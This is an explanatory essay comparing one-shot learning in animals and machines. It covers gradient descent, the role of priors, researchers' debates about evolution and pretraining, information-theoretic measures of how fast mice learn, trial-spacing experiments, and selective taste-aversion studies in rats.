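# One-shot learning in animals and machines: what the comparison shows and whether it sets a realistic target

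## The claim that animals learn from one experience and machines do not

One-shot learning is a lasting or usable change in behaviour after a single relevant experience. Psychologists study it in animals and people, and machine learning researchers try to reproduce it in computer programs that improve with data. The usual illustration compares a rat with such a program. A rat that falls ill once after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that food afterwards. An artificial neural network learning to read handwritten digits goes through a standard collection of 60,000 labelled images, about 6,000 for each digit, many times before its errors level off.

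Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made the same comparison with people in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. A person can learn a new handwritten character from one example and then recognise it in other people's handwriting, while the best networks of the time came close to human accuracy on digits after training on 60,000 images.

Many people in AI conclude from such comparisons that a much better way of learning exists in nature and that engineers could build it. Whether that follows depends on how much of a fast learner's speed comes from inherited structure, how much from earlier experience and how much from the learning process itself.

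In *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning*, Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson (2019) named the ability to learn from one experience as a significant difference between animals and machines. Their example was a child who sees a single photograph of a giraffe with a birthmark on its ear, and can then recognise both other giraffes and that particular one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a looser claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means handling new cases well after learning from old ones. It is closely related to one-shot learning, but Sutskever did not specify a number of examples.

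### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, which pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and the weights together determine what the network does. They usually start at random values, so an untrained network gives useless answers. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives a plain account of what happens next. A training program feeds the network an example to which it already has the correct answer. A formula called the loss function scores the gap between the network's answer and the correct one. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the gap:

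new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Researchers call this procedure gradient descent, and the program repeats it over a very large number of examples.

A toy case shows why the examples have to be repeated. Suppose a network must tell cats from fur hats. It has one weight for "has fur" and one for "has whiskers", and it scores each object by adding the weights of the features present. A cat should score 1 and a hat 0. Both weights start at zero, so the first cat scores 0, and the correction raises both weights to 0.5. After this one example, the cat scores 1. Next comes a hat, which has fur but no whiskers. It scores 0.5, and the correction returns the fur weight to zero. The hat now scores correctly, but the cat's score has dropped to 0.5. If the two keep alternating, the cat's error halves every round and is about 0.001 after ten rounds.

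Training a large network on something new can erase abilities it already had, because each weight serves many purposes. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard protection is to train in small steps over mixed, repeated examples, which is a large part of why conventional training is slow.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by the same rule. In pretraining, the long first phase, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, and a program adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

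Reinforcement learning, or learning which actions bring reward by trying them, usually comes later and provides much less feedback. A model practising on a mathematics problem may make hundreds of attempts. The training program checks which attempts reached the right answer and strengthens every step in those, including wrong turns. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

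Lake and colleagues examined in detail the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. A network called DQN played for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer with about two hours of practice. An improved version eventually reached 83 per cent of the gamer's score, but after two hours of play it was below 3.5 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for random play. Both networks are a decade old, and each began the game with random weights.

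Because this kind of training is gradual, critics doubted that it could explain quick learning. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers claimed that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain one-shot learning in humans and other animals. Rothschild, who quotes Carruthers, considers this claim no longer plausible now that networks play chess, write poetry and solve Olympiad problems. He distinguishes the slow adjustment of weights during training from a trained network's fast handling of new inputs. His evidence concerns what trained networks can do, and it does not show that training can be faster.

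### The argument in steps

The route from the rat to a research programme has four steps:

1. Animals change their behaviour durably after one event.
2. Trained machines need thousands or millions of examples for a comparable change.
3. So animals have a better way of learning.
4. So machines could have it too.

Observation can settle how many trials an animal or a machine needs to learn something, where a trial is one occurrence of the event to be learned from, as the experimenter counts it. Concluding that animals have a better way of learning also requires the premise that the two learners start with comparable priors, which people who use the argument often leave out. A learner's prior is everything, inherited or acquired, that makes it favour some conclusions before the new evidence arrives. Innate structure is the part of the prior that comes from the genome and development rather than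 from the individual's own experience.

Some arithmetic shows how much the missing premise matters. Suppose a learner avoids a food once it rates the odds that the food caused its illness at 10 to 1 or better, and suppose each bout of illness after eating that food multiplies the odds by ten. A learner that starts at even odds needs one bout. A learner that starts at 1 to 1,000 needs four. They follow the same rule and differ only in where they began. In general:

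trials needed = log(required odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ log(factor by which one event shifts the odds)

The starting odds are the prior, and the factor that multiplies them represents how much the learner extracts from each event. A learner that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 but multiplies them by 10,000 at each event also needs only one event, and it does have a better way of learning. Counting trials alone cannot distinguish it from the animal that began at even odds.

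A reviewer raised this objection early with Lake and colleagues, arguing that people come to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, whereas the network starts from nothing, so the two are not doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed that "People never start completely from scratch", which they took to be the reason people learn so fast. They wanted machines to have a richer starting point, including an early grasp of how objects move and of other agents' goals. They deliberately took no position on whether genes or infant experience supply that starting point.

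The concession shifts the claim from animals having a better way of learning to their having a better starting point, which engineers would then need to supply to machines. Prior experience of the kind available in 2016 did help, though modestly. Lake and colleagues cite a network that, after learning 13 Atari games, could reach scores in one or two million frames of a new game that might otherwise have taken four or five million. They informally estimated that people reached those scores in a few minutes. They suspected that more data alone would not close the gap, because a fixed network might never form the right internal representations (ways of encoding what it perceives).

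The hippocampal model of Kowadlo and colleagues also relies on prior learning. Its slow component first learns common visual features from repeated passes over many images. The fast component then sees a small set of new characters once and is tested on whether it can match them later. Kowadlo and colleagues describe one-shot learning in animals similarly, as memorising an experience by combining concepts the animal already has. The same qualification applies to their giraffe example, since a child who learns "giraffe" from one photograph has already seen a great many other things.

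### Three targets under one name

When people ask for machines that learn like animals, they may be asking for any of three things.

Learning from scratch would mean mastering something from one experience with no useful prior. A simple contrast between rat and network suggests this target, but it is the most ambitious one and the one with the least support from animals. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, present animals and children as the model for machine learning but grant that no natural organism starts from a randomly initialised network. Animals inherit a nervous system typical of their species, which develops on a schedule that shapes what they can learn and how quickly.

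Fast adaptation is a less demanding ability, in which a learner with a rich prior learns one new thing from one experience, as when a rat learns to avoid a food or a child learns to recognize a giraffe. Machines have a version of this called in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The related term "few-shot learning" refers to learning from a handful of examples instead of one.

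Continual learning means keeping new learning permanently and accumulating it without erasing the old. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts have to build a new model with new data when circumstances change. They list recent methods that adjust a model while it is in use, but consider these minor variations on a rigid system. Karpathy compared the missing process to sleep. He suggested that a person builds up something like the text in a model's working memory during the day, and that the brain distils some of it into its own weights at night. He saw no equivalent in language models as of October 2025.

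A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A chatbot that follows a new rule only until the conversation ends adapts quickly but does not learn continually. A game-playing program that improves steadily over ten thousand hours may be learning continually without having learned anything in one shot.

Forecasts about continual learning also vary widely. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution for some years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

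### Sutton, Karpathy and Patel on animals and evolution

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, made his case from animals in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. Squirrels, he pointed out, are not taught with examples paired with correct answers. Researchers call that supervised learning, and Sutton thought it obvious that it "is not something that happens in nature". In his account, an animal predicts, tries things, sees the consequences and adjusts throughout its life. He wants machines to learn the same way from their own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, updating their weights as they go, with no separate training period.

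This is a different claim from one-shot learning. A squirrel that needed two hundred tries to open a new bird feeder would still fit Sutton's account. His target is continual learning, and the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, calls for "agents that learn continually". He also cannot appeal to the speed of existing trial-and-error methods, which Dupoux and colleagues call notoriously sample-inefficient, meaning that they need a lot of data to reach a given level of performance. Sutton himself calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

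Rothschild accepts that no animal receives a labelled training set, but thinks brains may construct something close to one. If a brain constantly predicts its next sensation, the sensation that arrives serves as the correct answer. Rothschild also points to dopamine signals in mammals, which track the difference between expected and actual reward much as one standard reinforcement-learning method does. He treats this evidence as suggestive. It concerns the kind of feedback animals get more than how many events they need to learn.

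Karpathy's reply to Sutton starts with what animals have at birth. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born. "That's not reinforcement learning", he told Patel; evolution built it in. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing according to an inherited plan, and that animals use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, so engineers train networks to imitate text from the internet instead. Karpathy calls this pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a network its initial knowledge and abilities.

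The zebra is good evidence that complex behaviour can come with almost no learning, but it is weaker evidence about the rat. A genome could not specify which novel food will make a particular rat ill, so the rat must learn something from the event, though it might inherit a readiness to connect illness with food.

Patel objected that the genome is far too small to store a brain's connections one by one. "Evolution does not give us the knowledge, really", he said. In his view, evolution supplies the algorithm that finds the knowledge. Pretraining supplies knowledge directly, so the comparison with evolution seems to fail. Karpathy partly agreed, accepting that the genome must encode some learning algorithms in highly compressed form. He said that pretraining fills the network with facts and, separately, sets up internal circuits for tasks such as in-context learning. He would like to keep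 the circuits and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects holds models back.

Patel's distinction matters because, if evolution mainly found a superior learning algorithm, the claim that animals have a better way of learning survives the objection about priors. But a genome could pass on more than an algorithm or a store of knowledge. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, had already accepted that the genome cannot specify the brain's wiring diagram. He still argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. In his view, the genome holds compressed rules for building a highly structured brain, and that structure lets animals learn rapidly. A readiness to blame food for sickness is a prior of this kind, since it covers food in general and would take up very little room in the genome.

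Patel suggested that imitating human text might give a model a sound basis for later learning from experience. Sutton would not count this pretraining as a prior. He argued that a prior must be a first guess at some truth that later events can check, and that a model with no goal has no such truth to guess at. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. His objection about priors is weaker against a model that later trains by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, because those outcomes provide the test he asks for.

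Patel made his own version of the argument in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues from human sample efficiency, not from learning after a single experience. He estimates that a frontier model trains on nearly a million times as many words as a person encounters while growing up. He repeats the point about the genome and likens evolution's role to choosing a network's settings and loss function, while the weights are fitted during the individual's lifetime.

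His second reply grants the objection and supposes that pretraining only catches up with evolution. Patel argues that an educated person can still learn a new programming language without a hundred professors to help, while a pretrained model needs large numbers of expert-made examples and practice tasks for each new skill. This changes the comparison from learning from scratch to fast adaptation, where both learners have a rich prior. The priors may still be unequal, since a person who already programs may have a more suitable one. The argument also covers only learning by training, and leaves out what a model can pick up from a manual placed in its input.

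Even if animals do have a better way of learning, engineers might not be able to build it. *The neuroscience of transformers* describes the brain as an "existence proof" that large networks of simple units can support flexible cognition. But evolution shaped that brain. Dupoux and colleagues want to reproduce that history in simulation, with an inner loop in which an agent learns during its life and an outer loop that adjusts what the agent starts with. They acknowledge that each simulated life gives the outer loop only one data point, so the method would need millions of lives, each with millions of learning steps.

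Machines do have one advantage that animals lack. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital learner could do it once and pass the result to its copies as a starting point. Patel's essay applies similar reasoning to current methods: a company can afford to train a model that uses data very inefficiently, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

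## How many trials animals need, from taste aversion to laboratory choice tasks

The first step of the argument is that animals change their behaviour durably after one event. This has been observed for some kinds of learning, but for other kinds the same animals need thousands of trials. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, collected examples of both and found that the amount learned per experience varied by a factor of about 10,000, even within one species. One of the experiments came from Meister's own laboratory at Caltech.

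### Learning from a single event

In the usual taste-aversion experiment, a rat drinks something with an unfamiliar flavour, such as water sweetened with saccharin. The experimenter then makes it ill, often with an injection of lithium chloride. Some days later, the experimenter offers the same flavour again and compares the rat's intake with that of control rats that had the drink or the injection but not the two together. The controls are needed because a rat that has recently been ill may drink less of everything. Meister notes that a single experience is enough if the food causes intense nausea. The illness need not follow at once. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, list learning across gaps of minutes or even hours among the established facts about conditioning, which means learning a link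 between a signal and what follows it.

Fear conditioning is quicker to run. A rat or mouse hears a tone and gets an electric shock, and when the tone sounds again the animal freezes. The experience lasts seconds, but according to Meister it changes the animal's behaviour for several hours, with near-perfect recognition of the tone.

In the Bruce effect, a pregnant mouse terminates the pregnancy about half the time if she meets a strange male, who might kill her pups, but not if she meets her mate again. The bodily response is innate, and she only has to learn to recognise her mate by his odour. Experimenters count the mating as one event, but Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, point out that forming a proper memory of the odour takes several hours of exposure, so a single trial can include a lot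 of experience.

Animals can also learn from a reward in one trial. Rosenberg and colleagues cite bees that stick out their tongues at a new odour after a single pairing with sugar, and rodents that dig for food in a scented bowl after a few pairings. In each case the animal learns one yes-or-no response to one signal. Rosenberg and colleagues think that fear conditioning and the Bruce effect probably depend on specialised brain circuits. If so, these cases are good evidence that one-shot learning exists but weaker evidence that animals have a general method for it.

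### Thousands of trials for a simple choice

Much of what neuroscientists know about decision-making comes from tasks that animals learn slowly. In one of the most popular, a mouse turns a small steering wheel with its paws to indicate whether a pattern has appeared on the left or right of a screen. Its performance stops improving after about 10,000 trials, when it is right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The training takes three to six weeks. Meister observes that a wild mouse grows from a newborn into a parent in six weeks. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of 22 research groups, has organised its work around such a task.

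Monkeys are slow at such tasks too. A macaque learning to look left or right to match the direction of a pattern's motion needs many weeks and many thousands of trials to get what Meister calls "halfway good" at it. In another experiment, monkeys learned to reach for whichever of eight positions a cue indicated. After 8,500 trials and many intermediate training stages, they were right 80 per cent of the time. Rats learning to tap twice, 700 milliseconds apart, still missed that interval by about a quarter after some 14,000 trials.

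Rosenberg and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the choice tasks must lie in connecting the signals to the movements, since the animals tell the signals apart easily and make the movements naturally. They also suggest that the scores may understate what the mice know, because mice still want to explore inside the apparatus and can do so only by giving wrong answers.

### Mice in a labyrinth

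Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a task with many decisions and no training. They built a labyrinth of opaque corridors with six levels of two-way forks, for a total of 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. A short tunnel joined it to an ordinary cage. One dead end held a water port, which released a small drop when a mouse poked it and then shut off for 90 seconds.

Twenty mice each had access to the maze for one night, spending seven hours in darkness while an infrared camera filmed them from below. The experimenters opened the tunnel in the evening and stayed away until the session ended. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only in the maze. The other ten had food and water in the cage and got nothing from the port. The experimenters left one of these out of the analysis because it barely entered the maze.

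All ten thirsty mice found the maze's water port within about 33 minutes, in fewer than 17 visits. Early trips from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps between junctions, while the shortest route takes six. After about ten rewards, the rate of wrong turns had fallen to a little over a third of its starting level. Late in the night, about three quarters of the trips followed the shortest route, and the fastest took two seconds.

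At least five of the ten mice improved suddenly. One found the water port after 75 seconds, and at 1,380 seconds it abruptly began collecting water five times as often. At 2,070 seconds it began, just as abruptly, to take long direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze. Averaging over many mice would make such learning look gradual.

The experimenters checked whether the mice were following a scent trail. After several hours they rotated the maze 180 degrees for four mice, so that any marks on the walls or floor now led to the wrong place. Three of the four went straight to the real water port on their next visit, and the fourth made one visit to the wrong spot first. By that stage, at least, the mice were not relying on marks in the maze.

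The best example of one-shot learning in the labyrinth was the return to the exit, which did not involve water. With few exceptions, the 19 mice made their first return from a dead end at the deepest level of the maze, without a wrong turn. That takes six correct choices in a row, with three options each time. A mouse choosing at random would succeed once in 729 attempts, or once in 64 if it never doubled back. The mice were not retracing their steps, since the way in and the way out often shared only the central junction.

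### Measuring what an animal has learned

Ten rewards in a labyrinth and 10,000 trials at a wheel are hard to compare, because the tasks are so different. Meister puts them on one scale by working out how many possible rules the animal has to choose among. Suppose a task has *m* situations and *n* possible actions, and one action is right in each situation. There are then n^m ways to pair situations with actions. The complexity of the task, *C*, is the logarithm of that number to base 2:

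C = log₂(n^m) = m log₂ n

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A mouse that must either freeze or carry on when it hears a particular tone has two possible actions in one situation, which amounts to one bit.

*C* is the most an animal can learn from the task. To find what it did learn, *L*, Meister subtracts the uncertainty that remains in its choices after training. If p(j|i) is the probability that the trained animal takes action *j* in situation *i*, then

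L = m log₂ n + Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term never increases the total. If an animal always chooses correctly, the second term is zero and L equals C. If it still guesses, the two terms cancel and L is zero.

In the labyrinth the number of options differs between junctions, and the bits for each junction add up. The first junction offers two ways on. Each of the next five offers three, counting the way back:

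C = log₂ 2 + 5 log₂ 3 ≈ 1 + 7.9 = 8.9 bits

Rosenberg and colleagues count three options at the first junction too, which gives 9.5 bits. With about ten rewards, either figure is roughly 0.9 bits per reward.

The wheel task has two situations and two actions, so C is 2 bits. At 85 per cent correct, the mouse has learned

L = 2 × (1 + 0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15) ≈ 2 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.41) ≈ 0.78 bits

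Spread over 10,000 trials, that is about 0.00008 bits per trial, roughly 11,000 times less than in the labyrinth.

The same method applies to the other tasks, including the classic puzzle box, in which a cat must find which of the several hundred actions it tries opens the door.

| Task | Bits learned | Experiences | Bits per experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse fears a tone | up to 1 | 1 shock | up to 1 |
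| Cat escapes from a puzzle box | about 8 | 5 to 20 successes | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Mouse finds water in the labyrinth | up to 8.9 | about 10 rewards | up to 0.9 |
| Monkey reaches for one of eight positions | 13.7 | 8,500 trials | 0.0016 |
| Mouse turns the wheel | 0.78 | 10,000 trials | 0.00008 |

Task complexity doesn't explain why animals learn some tasks slowly. Mice master a labyrinth with 64 dead ends far sooner than a choice between left and right, although the labyrinth is much more complex.

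Meister warns that his figures could be off by a factor of two. The comparison between labyrinth and wheel also favours the labyrinth, because 8.9 bits assumes a perfect mouse, whereas 0.78 bits accounts for the wheel mouse's mistakes. If both tasks are scored for perfect performance, the gap shrinks to about 4,500-fold. Rosenberg and colleagues give 1,000-fold in their abstract. Any of these figures is large enough for Meister's purpose, but they all depend on what counts as an experience, and that choice matters a great deal for the labyrinth.

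### What a count of rewards leaves out

The thirsty mice spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, that is, heading for neither the water nor the exit. After a drink they went back to exploring about nine times out of ten. The mice that got no water in the maze explored for 95 per cent of their time there, and they spent almost as much of the night in the maze as the thirsty mice did (44 per cent against 47).

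A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 decisions an hour, and the first perfect trips to the water came well within the first hour. A mouse with ten rewards may therefore have made about 2,000 turns, each of which could have taught it something about the layout. Dividing the 8.9 bits by 2,000 turns gives about 0.0045 bits per turn, which is less than 60 times the rate at the wheel, compared with 11,000 times when only the rewards are counted. Counting every turn gives the lowest estimate of the mouse's learning rate, since it did not need every turn to learn the route.

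Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether the mice learned from unrewarded exploration. They found no sudden change in the routes of the unrewarded mice, but thought these animals might have built up a map that would show only when they needed it. Later work from the same laboratory suggests that mice do learn this way. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), mice solved a complex route through a three-dimensional labyrinth within a few rewards. Computer models of their behaviour suggested that much of the learning came before the first reward, as each mouse built an internal model of its surroundings. Experiments on escape support this more directly. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learned which of several routes to a shelter was shortest while exploring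 freely, before any threat, so if each threat counts as a trial, they needed no trials to learn it.

Exploration may also help explain why individual animals learn at such different speeds. The 14 mice in *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* took between 3 and 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with several solutions, and those that explored more at the start needed fewer days. This is a correlation, so some other trait, such as boldness, might cause both.

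The same problem affects comparisons with machines. The hours counted for the DQN network on Frostbite include all play, whether or not it scored, so the equivalent for a mouse is its time in the maze rather than its ten drops of water. The mouse still does well on that measure, needing about an hour in a maze it had never seen, though it arrived with a brain and body suited to running through tunnels.

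### Trials or time

Even with a simple signal and reward, the number of trials an animal needs depends on how the experimenter spaces them. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them a drop of sugar water shortly afterwards. They counted a mouse as having learned once it reliably licked between the tone and the drop. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and another about 600. Both spent roughly an hour a day in the apparatus, so the first group got 50 trials a day and the second got 6.

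The 60-second mice needed 94 trials on average and the 600-second mice 8.8. Further groups gave the same pattern:

| Time between trials | Trials needed | Trials × time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Over this range, a mouse needed about an hour and a half of training regardless of the number of trials, so nine out of ten trials in the 60-second group added nothing. The rule failed at the longest spacing, an hour between trials, where mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3. That is still few-shot learning, and other mice took 176 trials to learn the same association.

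Burke and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanations. Mice with 60-second spacing and only six trials a day learned no faster per trial than the other 60-second mice, so having fewer trials a day does not explain the result. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their six trials did not speed learning either. Playing extra unrewarded tones between the widely spaced trials did not slow learning. With electric shocks instead of rewards, tripling the time between shocks also cut the number of pairings needed to a third.

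Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, agree that spacing matters but dispute the rule. They argue that the number of trials depends on the informativeness of the signal, which they define as the average time between rewards divided by the average delay from the start of the signal to the reward. A light that comes on ten seconds before food is highly informative if food comes once an hour, but much less so if food comes every fifteen seconds. Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300, varying the spacing and the delay independently. Rats needed fewer trials when the ratio was higher, and spacing made no difference beyond its effect on the ratio.

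The main experiment of Burke and colleagues does not distinguish between the two rules, because the delay stayed the same and the ratio therefore rose in proportion to the spacing. Their second experiment does. When the mice got sugar water after only half of the tones, the time between rewards doubled, but so did the total time the tone was on for each reward, so the ratio stayed the same. Under the ratio rule, the mice should have needed as many rewards as before, but they needed 45 on average, about half as many. However, that average leaves out two of the ten mice, which never learned to lick, and Harris and Gallistel's results in rats favor the ratio rule. The two teams used different species, different equipment and different tests of when an animal has learned. The difference in tests may matter most, since Harris and Gallistel trace several earlier disagreements about the ratio in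 rats to how each team scored the first learned response.

Their experiment also produced one-trial learning with ordinary food. Excluding the two groups with the lowest ratios, 33 of 144 rats responded more to the light than to the apparatus in general from the first pairing onwards. The evidence was statistically significant for only 30 per cent of those 33 rats.

Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, explains why a single pairing can be enough. If an animal has been in a chamber for six hours when a noise comes on, and it gets a shock one second later, the shock rate is one per 21,600 seconds overall but one per second during the noise. The ratio of these rates is 21,600, which is 14.4 bits on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Meister's method gives the same event at most one bit. The figures do not conflict, because Gallistel measures how much information the noise gives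 about when the next shock will come, while Meister measures how many possible responses the animal has to choose among.

Smaller changes in procedure also affect how many trials animals need. In *Effects of Stimulus Timing on the Acquisition of an Olfactory Working Memory*, mice learned to compare two odours separated by a short delay. They needed about 306 trials when the reward came at a fixed time and about 449 when licking early brought it sooner. The task was otherwise the same, but each group had only five or six mice.

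Spacing could also account for a good part of the extra trials that the slow laboratory tasks take, since their trials come in quick succession, but a large gap would remain. Comparing how much animals learn per unit of time removes the effect of packing many trials into a session. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that a mouse learns less than 1 bit a month at the wheel and about 10 bits an hour in the labyrinth, which makes learning in the labyrinth about 6,000 times faster. But the mouse spends most of that month outside the apparatus. If it trained for an hour a day, learning in the labyrinth would be about 300 times faster per hour of training.

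### Fast and slow learning in the same animal

Animals can learn in one trial, but only on some tasks. The argument for a better way of learning starts from this ability, which animals show with nausea, shocks, a mate's smell and the way out of a tunnel. A mouse learning a choice task with a steering wheel needs thousands of trials, and a neural network also needs thousands of examples. The result of comparing animals with machines therefore depends largely on the task.

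Meister suggests that mice may learn some tasks slowly because they find the rules implausible. Nothing in a mouse's natural life would link a touch on a whisker, a lick to one side a second later and a drop of juice. If such a rule starts out 1,000 times less plausible than a link between the smell of food and food, Meister argues, the mouse should need evidence 1,000 times stronger, which could explain why the mouse needs thousands of trials to learn it.

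Low starting odds alone cannot make a task this slow. In the earlier food example, starting odds 1,000 times lower added only three trials, because each illness multiplied the odds by ten. For the same handicap to add 10,000 trials, each trial would have to multiply the odds by only about 1.0007. Something must also keep the mouse from learning much from each trial. Meister suggests that a mouse notices many accidental patterns, such as an itch on the same side as the water three times running, and that these keep displacing the experimenter's rule.

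Meister's other explanation is that the brain may start without a representation of the events in an artificial task and have to build one slowly before it can learn the rule. To test this, Meister proposes exposing animals for a few weeks to the signals and choices of a task they normally learn slowly, with no connection between the two and no reward. If building the representation is the slow step, these animals should then learn the rule much faster than animals new to the task.

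## Experiments on what animals are born ready to learn

Meister's explanation for slow learning assumes that animals bring expectations to an experiment, some of which they may have inherited. Experimenters can test for inherited expectations by keeping the number of trials fixed and varying which cue is paired with which consequence. An animal with a fast, general way of learning should learn every pairing quickly, provided it notices the cue and cares about the consequence. If it learns some pairings at once and others not at all, its speed depends on something specific to the pairing.

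Until the 1960s, many psychologists expected it to make little difference which cue was paired with which outcome. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes their view, called general-process learning theory. They believed the laws of learning were universal, so researchers could discover them with any convenient task, such as a rat pressing a lever.

### Taste or light, illness or shock

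The American psychologist John Garcia came to the question while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, so he suspected the taste of the water. When he added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats drank far less of it.

In 1966 Garcia and Koelling let rats lick a spout that delivered water flavoured with saccharin. Each lick also set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats ill with lithium or radiation and gave others a shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

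The reversal rules out simpler explanations. If the ill rats had ignored the light and noise because these were weak cues, the shocked rats should have ignored them too. Illness also wasn't simply a stronger punishment than shock, because shock worked better with the light and noise.

However, Garcia and Koelling had no control groups. Rescorla and Holland pointed out in 1976 that illness might make a rat wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and sounds, without the rat linking any cue to any consequence. Miller and Domjan found that such effects exist but fade quickly. A shock made rats avoid an unfamiliar light or noise immediately afterwards, but not five minutes later. Lithium made them avoid a new taste 35 minutes after the injection, but not six hours after.

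Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment in which temporary wariness could not produce the result. In a single trial, each rat's licks produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by lithium, a shock or a harmless salt-water injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and those that had received a shock got lithium, so all of these rats experienced both illness and shock, but only one of the two came straight after the cue. The rats then spent three days of sessions in the apparatus without shock or illness, to remove any fear of the place. On the sixth day, each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

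| Cue in the single trial | Illness followed | Shock followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin taste | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Flash of light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

In a later experiment, Miller measured behaviour other than drinking. Shocked rats froze when they heard a noise that had come before the shock, and rats that had been ill gaped and wiped their chins when they tasted saccharin again. Neither group responded this way to the other cue, so the rats' learning was itself selective, and the selectivity was not a product of the drinking test.

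A rat can still learn the other pairings. Domjan notes that rats have learned to avoid a taste because of shock under quite different conditions. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt*, pairings such as bright light with nausea took repeated exposure to learn, and the learning did not last as well as taste aversion. The evidence for selectivity is also limited. Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen of the roughly 3,000 published reports on taste aversion test both kinds of cue with both kinds of consequence.

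### Illness hours after a meal

Animals can also learn a taste aversion when illness comes hours after the taste. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, researchers gave rats saccharin once and injected them with lithium between 1 and 20 hours later. The rats learned to avoid the taste at delays of up to 8 hours, but not at 20. Rats can also learn to prefer a taste when the injection helps them. Garcia (1981) recalled giving sweet water to rats that lacked thiamine, then injecting them with the vitamin. The rats went on to drink more of the sweet water, and delaying the injection by 30 minutes made little difference.

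Domjan regards learning across delays of four to six hours as an exception to the general laws of learning, because researchers have not found it with other kinds of learning. Gallistel disagrees and thinks only relative time matters. When a laboratory rat first feels nauseous, it has lived for months without nausea, so the few hours since a new taste are short by comparison. He also cites rats that learned the correct arm of a T-shaped maze even though the food came an hour after their choice.

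Gallistel's account could explain the long delays, but it does not explain the selectivity. In Miller and Domjan's experiment, the light and the taste came equally soon before the illness, and the rats had gone equally long without illness beforehand. If learning depended only on timing, the rats would have learned equally about both.

### Experience before the experiment

Testa argued in 1974 that rats might learn the selectivity from experience. An adult rat has eaten many meals, and each one links a taste with feelings from its gut, while sights and sounds more often go with events outside its body.

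Domjan and colleagues tested this with five-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears had not yet opened. They put saccharin into the pups' mouths and, in place of a light, set them on smooth cardboard. Pups that became ill afterwards avoided only the saccharin, while shocked pups avoided only the cardboard. One-day-old pups gave similar results. Experience in the womb might still play a part, but Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more likely.

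The one-day-old pups, however, learned the taste aversion when the lithium came immediately but not when it came 30 or 90 minutes later. So the readiness to link taste with illness is present almost from birth, but the ability to learn across a long delay appears later. In related work, that ability developed at about the same time as other forms of working memory.

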